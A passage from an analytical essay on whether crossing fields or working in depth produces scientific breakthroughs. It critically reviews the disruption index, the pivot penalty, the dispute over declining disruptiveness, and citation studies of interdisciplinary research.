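Here d is the number of later papers that cite the work but not its sources, minus the number that cite both, divided by the number of all papers that cite the work. The term b is the number of citations to the work's top source divided by the number of citations to the work.

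The formula is awkward for a theory about dominant ideas because two papers that leave their predecessors behind equally often can get very different scores, with the higher score going to the paper whose rival has relatively fewer citations. Simulated annealing and the Metropolis algorithm each have about 24,000 citations, so b is close to 1 and the score for simulated annealing is about half of d. For Watson and Crick, b is only 0.02 because so few papers cite the triple helix, and the score is nearly all of d.

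### Atypical sources and disruption across 41 million papers

Li, Lin and Wu then looked for the same pattern in 49 million works from 1960 to 2024. A later version of their study kept the 41 million articles since 1965 with complete records. In both versions, papers with more atypical sources tended to have lower disruption scores. The correlation was negative in every broad domain, period and team size, and at every citation level.

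Scientists who like unusual sources might be less disruptive for other reasons. To rule this out, the team found 2,461 works that exist in two versions, such as a conference paper later expanded into a journal article. The versions were 2.5 years apart on average, and in 97.7 percent of cases no later paper cited both, so each has its own citation record. When the later version had more atypical sources, its disruption score tended to fall, by 0.0009 for each added point of atypicality. A rise of 20 points would lower the score by 0.018, which is a meaningful drop because a score of 0.02 is enough to put a paper among the most disruptive 5 percent.

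Comparing versions of the same paper is clever because the authors and topic stay the same. But authors often add references between versions, from 11 to 47 in one physics paper, and a longer list can lower the score by itself. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of unusual sources.

The same problem affects a second measure of breadth. Li, Lin and Wu used language models to estimate how far apart in meaning the fields in a paper's reference list are, and took the largest gap as the paper's span. They found that papers with a wider span were less disruptive. Yang used a similar measure and found no significant link with disruption after controlling for the number of references, team size and journal. So the negative correlation is probably partly due to other features of papers with a wide span, and the evidence that breadth itself prevents disruption is weaker than the sample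 size suggests.

The evidence on topics bears more directly on depth. The team took 136,831 papers with at least 500 citations and measured how closely each one's title and abstract resembled those of its most-cited source. Among papers with positive disruption scores, the more disruptive ones were closer in topic to that source. Similarity was 65 percentiles higher at the highest score than at zero, or 29 higher after controlling for field, period, team size and the difference in age and citations between the two works. Papers with atypical sources were further in topic from their top source, as expected when authors apply a known idea in a new area.

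However, the most consolidating papers are also very close in topic to their main source, and papers between the two extremes are the furthest away. Work that stays close to a dominant idea can overturn or entrench it, and a funder cannot use topical closeness to predict which.

A paper can also displace another without being a breakthrough. Li, Lin and Wu check their similarity measure on several examples, including a 1972 paper that improved a laboratory procedure for identifying the chemicals in lichens. Its most-cited reference is the 1970 version of the procedure. The two papers are very similar, and the later one scores 0.31 on disruption, which puts it in the top 1 percent of all 41 million papers. The new procedure was surely better, but few people would call it a breakthrough.

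Two further results support the case for depth. Disruptive papers were more likely than atypical ones to go years with little notice before a surge of citations, so studies that count citations over a short period may undervalue them. The number of highly atypical papers has also grown rapidly since 1965, but the number of highly disruptive ones has stayed about level. If unusual combinations were the main source of breakthroughs, one would expect the number of highly disruptive papers to have risen too.

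The team also asked a language model to sort highly cited papers into theories and methods. Methods were more disruptive, averaging 0.032 against 0.013, while theories had more atypical sources. This makes sense if displacement requires doing the same job better, because it is easier to show that one method beats another than that one theory does. Among the 5,000 most-cited works of each kind, theories were also more likely than methods to keep their place from one decade to the next. AI researchers mostly produce methods and can compare them on the same task, so displacement ought to be common in AI. For example, the transformer replaced the long short-term memory network.

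### Teams and inventors who stay close to home

In *Monodisciplinary collaboration disrupts science more than multidisciplinary collaboration*, Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024) compared articles in 13 journals across six disciplines, using each author's affiliation to assign them a discipline. Teams from one discipline wrote more disruptive articles than teams from several.

This fits badly with the usual case for convergence. It is compatible with Yang's small positive result, because a team from one discipline can still read widely. But an affiliation is only a rough guide to what someone knows. A physicist employed by a biology department counts as a biologist, so a team that combines two fields can look like a team from one. Thirteen journals are also a small sample compared with the tens of millions of papers in the citation studies.

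In *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, Kaplan and Vakili (2015) used software to find nanotechnology patents whose wording introduced a new topic. These patents were more likely to come from local search, in which inventors build on knowledge close to their own, than from broad search. Kaplan and Vakili explain this much as Kuhn would have, arguing that inventors need to work closely within an area to notice its anomalies. They also warn that inventors who stay too long in the only area they know can become blind to alternatives.

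Broad combinations, however, did better on the economic value of the patents. Someone who wants AI to become more useful might therefore favour breadth, while someone who expects advanced AI to need a new kind of idea might favour depth. One study of nanotechnology isn't enough to show that either is right.

### The pivot penalty

If depth matters, scientists should do worse when they leave the area they know. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, tested this with a measure of how far authors move between papers. They list the journals that an author cited over the previous three years, with the number of citations to each, and compare them with the journals in the new paper. The pivot is

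1 − cos(R_new, R_past)

where R_new and R_past are the two lists of counts. It is 0 if the author draws on the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if the new paper cites none of the old ones. Suppose an author has cited journal A 30 times and journal B 10 times, and then writes a paper that cites A 10 times and a new journal, C, 10 times. The cosine is 300 / (31.6 × 14.1), or 0.67, so the pivot is 0.33. For patents, which have no journals, the researchers used the codes that patent offices assign to technologies.

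The 2022 working paper covers 37 million papers and 1.8 million US patents, while the version published in *Nature* in 2025 covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents. The measure of success is the share of hits, again the top 5 percent by citations, but within each field and year. In the working paper, the hit rates were as follows:

| | Smallest pivots | Average | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|---|
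| Papers that became hits | 7.4% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Patents that became hits | 8.0% | 5% | 3.8% |

A paper whose authors stayed in their existing research area was more than three times as likely to become a hit as one whose authors moved the furthest. The hit rate falls steadily as authors move further, and this decline appears in 93 percent of the 154 fields. Hill and colleagues also found that small pivots had an even larger lead among the top 1 percent and the top 0.1 percent of papers by citations. This is evidence against a possible defense of bold moves, that they often fail but produce a few enormous successes.

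The penalty extends beyond citations from other scientists. Papers with the largest pivots were 43 percent less likely than those with the smallest to be cited in a later patent. Among patents, inventions with the largest pivots had an estimated market value 29 percent lower than those with the smallest. The researchers based these estimates on the company's share price when the patent was issued.

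The penalty has also grown over the past five decades, in 88 percent of scientific fields and 76 percent of patent classes. One explanation is that researchers now have to learn more to reach the frontier of a field, so newcomers start further behind.

Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots contained more atypical combinations of journals than other papers, but far fewer conventional ones. Researchers who move to a new area therefore seem to bring the unusual sources in the mix that Uzzi and colleagues found most successful, but to lack its conventional core. The two findings are compatible, and both imply that a new combination needs someone who knows the field well.

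### The test of COVID-19

In normal times, researchers may move because their old line of work is no longer productive, which would explain weak papers after a move. The pandemic gave many researchers a different reason to move, all at once. Nobody had studied COVID-19 before 2020, and by May of that year 4.5 percent of all new scientific papers were about it. The median pivot was 0.82 for COVID-19 papers and 0.60 for others.

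Papers from 2020 had had little time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by the past hit rate of the journals that accepted them. COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals on average, as one would expect when editors are eager for a subject. Yet the penalty for moving far from one's earlier work was just as visible among them. The 45 percent of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots did worse than papers on other subjects with a median pivot or smaller. The same pattern held when comparing papers by the same scientist, so the penalty did not arise only because weaker researchers moved further.

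### What one evaluator thought of the study

Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report one expert's assessment of the working paper for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. The evaluator praised the paper's broad applicability, strong data and policy relevance, and raised four concerns.

The evaluator thought the benefits of pivoting were under-explored. This seems the most important concern for science policy, because a pivot can hurt the scientist's citation record but benefit everyone else. For example, research on COVID-19 could begin only if some scientists pivoted to it.

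Another concern was that a scientist who changes field may write weak papers for a few years and strong ones afterwards. Because the main measure looks back only three years, the strong papers count as small pivots, and their success is wrongly attributed to staying in one field. Crick, who left physics for biology in the late 1940s, would be an example. Hill and colleagues partly answered this concern by comparing new papers with an author's entire earlier work, which gave similar results.

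The evaluator also suggested that changes in what journals want could explain some of the pattern. When Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person published in the same journal in the same year, the penalty was about 28 percent smaller, but most of it remained. This comparison can't rule out that the penalty arises because people put less effort into side projects.

Finally, the evaluator questioned measuring pivots by journals instead of fields. A neuroscientist who switches from studying vision to studying sleep may cite an entirely new set of journals, and so be counted as making a large pivot, without leaving neuroscience. So the penalty is evidence about unfamiliar literature in general, and only partly about crossing fields.

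### Moving away is different from joining insiders

The pivot penalty applies to researchers who move away from their previous work, whereas proposals for convergence usually have an outsider join researchers who continue theirs. If a neuroscientist with a pivot of 0.9 joins four AI researchers with pivots of 0.2 each, the team's average is 0.34. That is well below the 2020 median of 0.60, so by its average the paper counts as the work of people who hardly changed direction. Hill and colleagues report that the penalty persists in collaborations, so teamwork does not remove it for people who move far. They did not test whether insiders do better with an outsider among them.

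This distinction may also explain why Shi and Evans seem to have found the opposite, with more hits among papers from distant expeditions. Their measure depends on where a team publishes, while the pivot depends on what the team cites. Physicists who solve a biological problem with methods from physics, and cite mostly physics, make a long expedition but a small pivot. Those who drop their own literature and try to work as biologists make a large pivot. If this reading is right, outsiders are valuable for what they already know, and lose that advantage by starting again.

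Kuhn would have resisted a simple preference for specialists. He thought specialists expose anomalies through normal science, but he also observed that the people who invent a new paradigm are almost always very young or very new to the field. Newcomers have less invested in the old paradigm, which may make them more likely to replace it.

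## Does the disruption index measure breakthroughs?

Both views rely on results from the disruption index, and those results point in opposite directions. Yang found that papers whose references span more fields are slightly more likely to score above zero. Li, Lin and Wu found that papers with more atypical sources score lower. One of these results could be wrong, or the index could be a poor guide to breakthroughs, in which case neither result would help a funder much.

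### How the index became influential

Funk and Owen-Smith designed the index for patents, and two papers in *Nature* later made it famous. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied it to more than 24 million papers from 1954 to 2014 and found that scores fall as teams grow. According to Leibel and Bornmann, Wu and his colleagues concluded that large teams mostly work on established problems while small teams find new directions, and urged funders to look into what small teams contribute. This is awkward for advocates of convergence, because mixing fields usually takes more people.

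Four years later, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tracked the index across six decades of data on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Scores fell in every major field, and the paper linked the decline to scientists drawing on a narrower range of earlier work. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park teaches, more than 300 news outlets covered the study, and it was cited in US Congressional hearings and White House speeches.

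### Why a long reference list lowers the score

The earlier worked example shows the problem with the index. Of 100 later papers, 30 cite only the work, 10 cite both the work and at least one of its sources, and 60 cite only the sources, so the score is 0.2.

Now suppose the authors had written the same paper but listed more sources. Ten of the 30 papers happen to cite one of the added sources, so they move into the group that cites both, and the counts become 20 and 20. Another 100 papers cite one of the added sources but not the work itself, so the last group grows from 60 to 160. The score is now

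(20 − 20) / (20 + 20 + 160) = 0

The discovery and the 40 papers that cite it are the same. The first change alone would have reduced the score to 0, and the second alone would have halved it to 0.1.

Huang and Xie measured how the disruption index varies with the length of reference lists in 47 million papers. The average score falls steeply as lists get longer, turns negative at about 11 references and reaches its lowest point at about 30. Beyond that length it stays close to zero, so the index barely distinguishes between papers.

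They also repeated the calculation on ten randomly shuffled citation networks, much as Uzzi and colleagues did. Shuffling removes any information about which papers displaced which, yet the average score still fell by 0.0141 between the shortest reference lists and the lowest point, compared with 0.0165 in the real data. About 85 percent of the fall in the real data can therefore occur without any difference in disruptiveness. In the shuffled networks, almost no paper cites both a work and one of its sources, so the fall there comes entirely from the growing number of papers that cite only the sources.

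If two groups of papers differ in the length of their reference lists, their disruption scores will usually differ too, whether or not one group is more disruptive. Huang and Xie do not conclude that the index is pure noise, and their test does not show that it is.

### Small teams lose their advantage

Large teams tend to cite more works than small ones, which could make small teams look disruptive when they are not. To check, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until their reference lists had the same distribution of lengths as those of single-author papers. Disruption scores had fallen with team size before the deletion, but the recalculated scores rose with it. This happened whether Huang and Xie counted citations over two years, over thirty years or without a limit.

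Deleting references at random probably raises the scores of large teams too much. Authors who cite only ten works presumably choose the ten that matter most, while ten works drawn at random from a list of forty will include marginal ones that few later papers also cite. Larger teams also don't always cite more works. In the 2000s, the average single-author paper cited 32.9 works and the average four-author paper cited 27.9, and only teams of ten or more cited more than solo authors did. However, many solo papers have very short reference lists, and the index changes most steeply for those.

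Wu, Wang and Evans found that disruption falls with team size, but Petersen and colleagues found that it rises slightly. Because of this conflict, Leibel and Bornmann ran every reasonable version of the analysis on 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005. They reproduced both results from the same data by copying each team's statistical choices. Of 320 versions, 222 gave a significant negative effect of team size and 38 a significant positive one.

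Leibel and Bornmann dropped the versions of their analysis they could not defend, such as those that ignored differences between authors or counted citations for only five years. In 58 of the remaining 60, larger teams were significantly less disruptive, but the effect was tiny. On average, a team of seven scored about 5 percent of a standard deviation below a team of two. The gap between a median author and one in the top tenth was six times as large. They conclude that small and large teams contribute about equally.

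This weakens the concern that adding people in order to mix fields costs more disruption than the mix gains.

### A new index and six lists of breakthroughs

Huang and Xie also propose a replacement, the one-reference index. To score a paper, they apply the usual formula to each of its sources separately, ignoring the others, and average the results. Adding a source no longer enlarges the counts for the others, which removes the direct penalty for a long reference list.

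They tested both indices on the six lists of prize-winning and expert-chosen papers. The table shows how often a randomly chosen paper from each list scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how well the number of references alone separates the two groups.

| List | Papers | Disruption index | One-reference index | Length of reference list |
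|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Awards | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Nobel Prizes | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Lasker Awards | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Test of Time awards | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The standard index performs poorly overall. It does fairly well on Nobel Prize and Turing Award papers, although there are only 38 Turing Award papers. It is close to chance on the Test of Time awards, which are the larger of the two computer science lists and so the more relevant to AI. On two lists, it ranks the recognised papers below ordinary ones more often than above them.

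The new index looks far better, but part of its success may reflect citation counts. Suppose we compare two papers, each with a source that 300 later papers cite. The first paper has 1,000 citations, and 100 of the citing papers also cite the source, so its score against that source is (900 − 100) / (900 + 100 + 200) = 0.67. The second has 10 citations, and one of the citing papers also cites the source, so its score is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1 + 299) = 0.03. In both cases one in ten citing papers also cites the source, so the two papers displaced it equally, and the scores differ only because the first paper has more citations. Prize-winning papers usually have many citations, which could raise their scores. Huang and Xie showed that the length of the reference list cannot explain their result, but they report no such test for citation counts. Until someone runs one, the new index may measure little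 more than citation counts.

The same doubt applies to their main claim, that large teams are more disruptive. The average score on the new index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and the pattern holds in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. But papers by larger teams get more citations, and the new score also tends to rise as reference lists get longer, so Huang and Xie may have replaced a bias towards small teams with a bias towards large ones. The safest conclusion is that team size has little to do with disruption.

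### The dispute over the decline

The claim that science is becoming less disruptive has caused a longer dispute, which returned to *Nature* on 12 August 2026. Vincent Holst, Vincent Ginis and their colleagues had noticed that a paper gets the highest possible disruption score when a database lists no references for it. With no sources on record, the formula counts only the later papers that cite the work itself, so the score is N_F / N_F = 1.

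By Holst's count, reported in The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the 2023 analysis included about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1, most of them because they had no recorded references. When the critics checked a random sample, 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents did cite earlier work. Older records are more likely to lack references, so the false top scores cluster in the early decades, and the average falls as the records improve. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst and Ginis work, quotes Ginis as saying that "almost the entire decline" disappears after correction. In their *Nature* title, they say only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline.

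Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, had already replied to a draft of the critique. They removed every paper without references from the critics' own dataset and still found that the average paper's score fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also looked for the 100 sampled papers in Web of Science, the commercial database behind their main analysis, and found 48. The database had references for 45 of these, and their selection rules had already excluded the other three. INSEAD adds that a fifth of the works in the critics' data were items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books rather than research.

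This is a good answer about papers with no recorded references, but those are only the extreme case of missing data. Leibel and Bornmann found that only 2 percent of 8.6 million publications from 2000 to 2005 in their copy of Web of Science had all their cited works in the database. If a paper cites 40 works and the database can link eight, it is scored as if its reference list had only those eight. Park and colleagues controlled statistically for changing citation habits and data quality, which should remove some of this error, but it is hard to know how much.

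In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argue that the index would fall over time even if citation records were perfect. Scientists publish more papers each year and cite more works in each one, so the number of citations grows by about 5 percent a year, according to an estimate that Leibel and Bornmann cite. As a result, more papers cite a work's sources without citing the work itself. Longer reference lists also make papers that cite the work more likely to cite its sources too. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), Petersen and colleagues found no clear trend in the index for papers from 1995 to 2015 after adjusting for these changes.

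Park and colleagues anticipated this objection. In 2023 they compared each paper's real score with its scores in ten shuffled networks and found that the real scores fell over time relative to the shuffled ones. But this comparison corrects for only one of the two effects of longer reference lists. In a shuffled network, almost no later paper cites both a work and its sources, however long the list. A longer list can dilute the shuffled score but, unlike in the worked example, cannot move papers from the first group to the second. The comparison therefore doesn't remove this second effect, which looks like a real decline.

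### An inventory of 105 studies

Those who think the decline is real also point to the amount of evidence. For *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 1,587 works that cite four well-known papers on disruption, added some by hand and found 105 studies with data on the trend. The large majority reported a decline. The review is not independent, since Park, Leahey and Funk are three of its five authors, but it does list the exceptions and the objections. It includes the follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, for example, with the complaint that their data begin after the steepest part of the fall and leave out papers with fewer than ten references.

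Counting studies is not very informative because most of them use the disruption index or a close relative, and twenty took their data from the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph. If longer reference lists lower the score, they will lower it in all of these studies.

Studies that don't use citations are more useful. One team analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines in the disruptiveness of car models, scored by how closely they resemble one another, of Brazilian forró music, scored from its sound, and of Japanese woodblock prints, scored from their images. But these studies are mostly about products and art, and some may have a similar flaw. Among mobile phones, each company's first product lines scored highest, as expected when a first product has few predecessors to resemble.

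Results for AI are mixed. A study of AI research found that disruption rose after 2014, while a study of AI patents found a decline over the past two decades. Researchers also disagree about whether patents in general have become less disruptive. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology, after correcting for biases, including one caused by a change in US patent law.

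Science may have become somewhat less disruptive on average, but nobody has yet separated a real decline from the effects of longer reference lists and missing records. Even a real decline in the average would not mean fewer breakthroughs per year, because Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about level while the rest of the literature grew. Publishing more papers for the same number of breakthroughs is less efficient, but it doesn't by itself delay any particular discovery.

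### What researchers call groundbreaking

Even if analysts could fix all the technical faults, a high score would mean that later authors stopped citing a work's sources, which may not be what scientists mean by a breakthrough. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* by surveying researchers at Norwegian institutions. Each researcher rated three of their own papers, one each with high, intermediate and low citation counts, and said whether they considered each paper groundbreaking. After exclusions, the sample had 1,214 papers by 459 researchers, who called 27 percent of the papers groundbreaking.

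Leibel and colleagues compared papers by the same author and controlled for field, year, type of contribution and number of references. The papers that authors called groundbreaking had slightly lower disruption scores than the others, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also tested a variant of the index that counts a later paper as citing both the work and its sources only if it cites at least five of those sources. This variant showed no reliable link in either direction. Both versions did worse when the analysis included only the papers with the best citation data, so poor citation records do not explain the results.

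Authors are not neutral judges of their own work, and the survey left "groundbreaking" undefined. The scores also cover only five years of citations, which is short for a breakthrough. But respondents used the word sensibly, as they were far more likely to apply it to papers they rated highly for both originality and importance than to papers that fell short on either.

Most breakthroughs do not overturn accepted work. Leibel and colleagues cite an analysis by Wuestman, Hoekman and Frenken of 335 papers behind *Science* magazine's Breakthroughs of the Year. Of these, 77 percent answered a known question in line with existing theory, and only 11 percent challenged the accepted literature. Later authors who cite a result that confirms a theory have good reason to cite the theory too, which lowers the result's disruption score. This probably helps explain why the index does so badly on the *Science*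 list.

The index matches scientists' judgments better when they are asked specifically about disruption. In *Displacing Science* (2024), which uses the same 41 million papers as Li, Lin and Wu, the works that surveyed scholars nominated as disruptive averaged 0.21, in the top 2 percent. The works they nominated as developing earlier ideas averaged −0.01, in the bottom 13 percent. The index can identify famous cases of displacement, but it is less clear that it can do so among ordinary papers, because most of them score very close to zero.

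Country rankings suggest that the disruption index does not measure breakthroughs. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reanalysed the data from a study of ageing scientists and ranked countries by the share of their papers that score above zero. Iraq came first with 57.5 percent and Nigeria second with 56 percent, while India was 26th with 34.3 percent and China 66th with 26.9 percent. The ten highest-scoring countries published an average of 1,836 papers each, compared with 27,196 for the ten lowest. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small research systems may replace widely known references with local ones. Poor coverage of local journals could also produce high scores, as missing references do for old papers. They add that a paper cited by only three later papers can score 0.33, if two of them cite none of its references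 and the third cites at least one.

Similarly, *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) reports that Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors traced many high disruption scores in the social sciences to relabelled ideas, missing citations and subfields that ignore one another.

### Why the same index gave opposite signs

Yang used the same formula as Li, Lin and Wu, and each sample had about 40 million papers. Their results differ partly because Yang mostly measured breadth by the spread of fields, while Li, Lin and Wu measured it by atypical pairs of journals. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yang also tested atypical pairs and found a positive link with disruption.

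A more likely explanation is that the studies controlled for different things. Yang compared articles with the same number of references. Li, Lin and Wu grouped papers by domain, period, team size and citations, so papers in the same group could still have reference lists of very different lengths. Authors who search widely for sources probably cite more of them. If so, papers with atypical sources would have longer reference lists, which would lower their disruption scores. That could produce a negative correlation even if atypical sources had no effect of their own.

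Yang's positive result may also be an artefact, for a different reason. Suppose two papers in the same field each cite 30 works. The first takes all 30 from its own field, while the second takes 15 from that field and 15 from another. A later paper in the field has 30 sources it might cite alongside the first paper, but only 15 alongside the second. Fewer later papers will therefore tend to cite both the second paper and its sources, which raises its score even if it displaced nothing. Yang's effect was about half a percentage point, small enough for this to explain it.

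Holding the number of references constant may not be right, either. Leibel and Bornmann raise this problem for team size, and it applies equally to breadth. If work across fields needs a longer list, comparing only lists of equal length removes part of what crossing fields does, but ignoring length keeps all of the index's bias. Yang's result describes what happens when authors spread a fixed number of references more widely. Li, Lin and Wu's result also reflects everything else that distinguishes papers with unusual sources.

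Li, Lin and Wu's comparison of two versions of the same paper avoids some of these problems, but not the effect of reference-list length. The score fell by 0.018 for a 20-point rise in atypicality. In Huang and Xie's data, the average score is 0.0165 lower for papers with about 30 references than for those with the shortest lists, of about five. Added references alone could therefore explain a fall of about 0.018 if a very short list grew to 30 or more. They would explain much less on average if a list grew from 20 to 40, because the curve is much flatter there. Individual papers' scores can fall much further than the average, though, as the drop from 0.2 to 0 in the worked example shows. Added references could therefore explain much of the result, depending on how long the lists were to begin with.

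*Displacing Science* repeats the comparison on 3,382 papers with a measure of atypicality based on words instead of journals, and the disruption score again falls as papers become more atypical. This makes it less likely that longer reference lists merely made the sources look more unusual. However, the word-based measure does not remove the direct effect of a longer list on the disruption score, because a paper that gains new topics in revision usually gains references as well.

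A better test would use only the revised papers whose reference lists stayed the same length, and check whether their scores still fell when their sources became more atypical. Switching to the one-reference index would not settle the question, because that score rises with citations. Papers that add a few atypical sources to a conventional core get more citations, so they would probably score higher whether or not they displaced earlier work. These faults do not affect the hit rates that support the recombination view or the pivot penalty that supports the depth view, because those measures do not use either index.

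## Does crossing fields cause breakthroughs, and how soon?

Without the disruption index, the case for crossing fields rests on citation counts, prizes and scientists' careers. Most of this evidence is correlational. Scientists choose whether to cross fields, and funders and editors choose which projects and papers to accept, so papers that cross fields could do better or worse for reasons unrelated to the mix of fields.

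### Nearby fields or distant ones

In 2015, two teams reached opposite conclusions about whether papers benefit from combining distant fields. Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, analysed 9.2 million papers from 2000 to 2012, using a map of science that arranges 554 subdisciplines by similarity. For every pair of subdisciplines that at least 30 papers had cited together, they compared how often those papers were cited with the average for all papers citing either subdiscipline, so a score of 1 is average. Scores rose steadily with distance, from 1.26 for the closest tenth of pairs to 1.72 for the farthest tenth. In electrical engineering and computer science, they rose from 1.25 to 2.46.

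Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, studied 62,408 papers from 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science and one branch of physics, and counted citations over five years. They found no significant link between citations and the Rao-Stirling index, which combines variety (how many fields a paper cites), balance (how evenly its references spread over them) and disparity (how far apart the fields are). When they tested the three separately, variety was associated with more citations, and balance and disparity with fewer, so the effects cancelled out in the combined index.

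The estimates of Yegros-Yegros and colleagues imply that, for a paper with an average number of citations, one standard deviation more variety (nearly five extra fields) raises citations by about 17 percent. The same increase in balance lowers them by about 9 percent, and in disparity by about 5 percent. Each link also followed an inverted U. Citations peaked at around 18 fields, while the average paper cited between eight and nine. They also peaked at a disparity of about 0.29, while the average was 0.58, so most papers would have done better with sources that were closer together. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues call the best-cited mix "proximal interdisciplinarity", in which a paper has a clear home field and takes a few references from each of many neighbouring ones.

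The studies differ most in what they compare. Larivière and colleagues scored pairs of subdisciplines, so a paper that cites two subdisciplines counts towards one pair and a paper that cites ten counts towards 45. In their data, papers that cite more subdisciplines also receive more citations, so well-cited papers weigh heavily in the averages. This helps explain why the average pair scored 1.54. Rare, distant pairs probably come mostly from papers with long and varied reference lists. The gain from distance may therefore come partly from the length or breadth of those lists, and the study did not control for either.

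A single reference is also enough to create a pair. A paper with 39 references on cancer and one on air pollution counts as linking the two subjects, though Yegros-Yegros and colleagues would score it very low on balance. The finding that papers linking distant subjects are cited more may therefore reflect the pattern Uzzi and colleagues found, that a few unusual sources help in an otherwise familiar list. Papers in the highest-scoring pair, child abuse and leukaemia, received 27.5 times the citations usual for papers citing work on child abuse, probably because a few of them were extremely well cited.

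Yegros-Yegros and colleagues probably overstated the benefit of citing more fields. Papers with longer reference lists cite more fields and collect more citations, and the team controlled for list length only roughly. Five years may also be too short to judge work that combines distant fields.

*Interdisciplinarity and Impact* (Wang, Thijs and Glänzel, 2015) examined short-run and long-run citations to about 646,000 papers from 2001. It compared papers in the same journal, controlling for the number of authors, pages and references. One standard deviation more disparity went with about 2.4 percent fewer citations over the first three years, but 5.8 percent more over 13 years. Variety showed the same reversal on a smaller scale. Evenly spread references went with fewer citations in the long run, as in the study by Yegros-Yegros and colleagues.

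| Study | What it compared | Years of citations | Papers that combined more distant fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larivière and colleagues | Pairs of subdisciplines | Up to 13 | Score of 1.72 for the farthest pairs, 1.26 for the closest |
| Yegros-Yegros and colleagues | Papers in four fields | 5 | About 5% fewer citations per standard deviation |
| Wang, Thijs and Glänzel | Papers in the same journal | 3 | About 2% fewer citations per standard deviation |
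| Wang, Thijs and Glänzel | Papers in the same journal | 13 | About 6% more citations per standard deviation |

The 13-year result within journals is the most trustworthy of the four, and it suggests that distance eventually helps a little. This fits the half-point gain in disruption that Yang found for breadth. But a 6 percent increase in citations for the average paper is weak evidence about breakthroughs, which are far from average. Researchers still disagree even about the average. *Beyond citation-based metrics* (2026) describes the findings as "highly inconsistent and even contradictory".

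### Prize-winning physics

Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, studied breakthroughs directly. They used the American Institute of Physics' subject codes to measure how widely each of 230,854 articles from eight American Physical Society journals drew on the subfields of physics. They identified 61 of these articles as outstanding, of which 19 were tied to Nobel Prizes and 56 appeared on the society's lists of milestones, with 14 in both groups.

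The 61 Nobel papers were no more interdisciplinary than the rest. Their average Rao-Stirling index was 0.31, the same as for the whole collection. After controls, they scored slightly lower than other papers, by 0.049, which is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.07). Seventeen were in the top fifth for interdisciplinarity, compared with the 12 expected by chance, a difference too small to mean much. Some Nobel-winning work did cross fields. Precision laser spectroscopy, for instance, combined materials science, chemistry and atomic physics. But the papers on cooling and trapping atoms with laser light scored low.

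Sixty-one papers are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The comparison also covers only physics, so crossing fields here means something like moving from nuclear physics to the physics of solids. It would miss a physicist who solved a problem in biology and published the answer in a biology journal.

Fontana and colleagues also tested two measures that supporters of recombination rely on. The first scores papers for citing pairs of sources that nobody had cited together before. This score was no more strongly linked to later citations in the real data than after the citations were shuffled at random. That casts doubt on the higher odds of success that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan reported for papers with new pairs, though the test covered only physics papers from a single year. The second measure, the atypicality score of Uzzi and colleagues, had a correlation of 0.89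 with the Rao-Stirling index. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that most pairs of journals from different fields are not atypical, but Fontana and colleagues scored pairs of subfields instead of journals, which probably brings the two measures closer together.

### What reviewers filter out

Nearly all these studies include only published papers, which can mislead if reviewers treat interdisciplinary work differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers receive 100 ordinary manuscripts and 100 interdisciplinary ones, and that ten in each group would become hits if published. They accept 50 ordinary manuscripts, including eight of the future hits, but only 25 interdisciplinary ones, including seven. The hit rate among published papers is then 16 percent for ordinary work and 28 percent for interdisciplinary work, even though the submissions were equally good, because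 reviewers were harsher on the interdisciplinary manuscripts.

Xiang and colleagues could check for this because their data from physical science journals include rejected manuscripts. Acceptance was 0.9 points higher for broad references and 1.2 points lower for broad topics. Individual reviewers showed the same pattern, giving 0.7 points more positive reviews for broad references and 0.4 points fewer for broad topics.

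The bias from filtering therefore depends on how a study measures interdisciplinarity. Studies that measure topics may slightly overrate interdisciplinary work, because journals hold papers on broad topics to a higher standard, while studies that measure references may slightly underrate it. Either bias is probably minor in this part of science, since the journals accepted a little over half of the manuscripts in the sample. Shifts of about one point cannot explain why some kinds of paper become hits two or three times as often as others.

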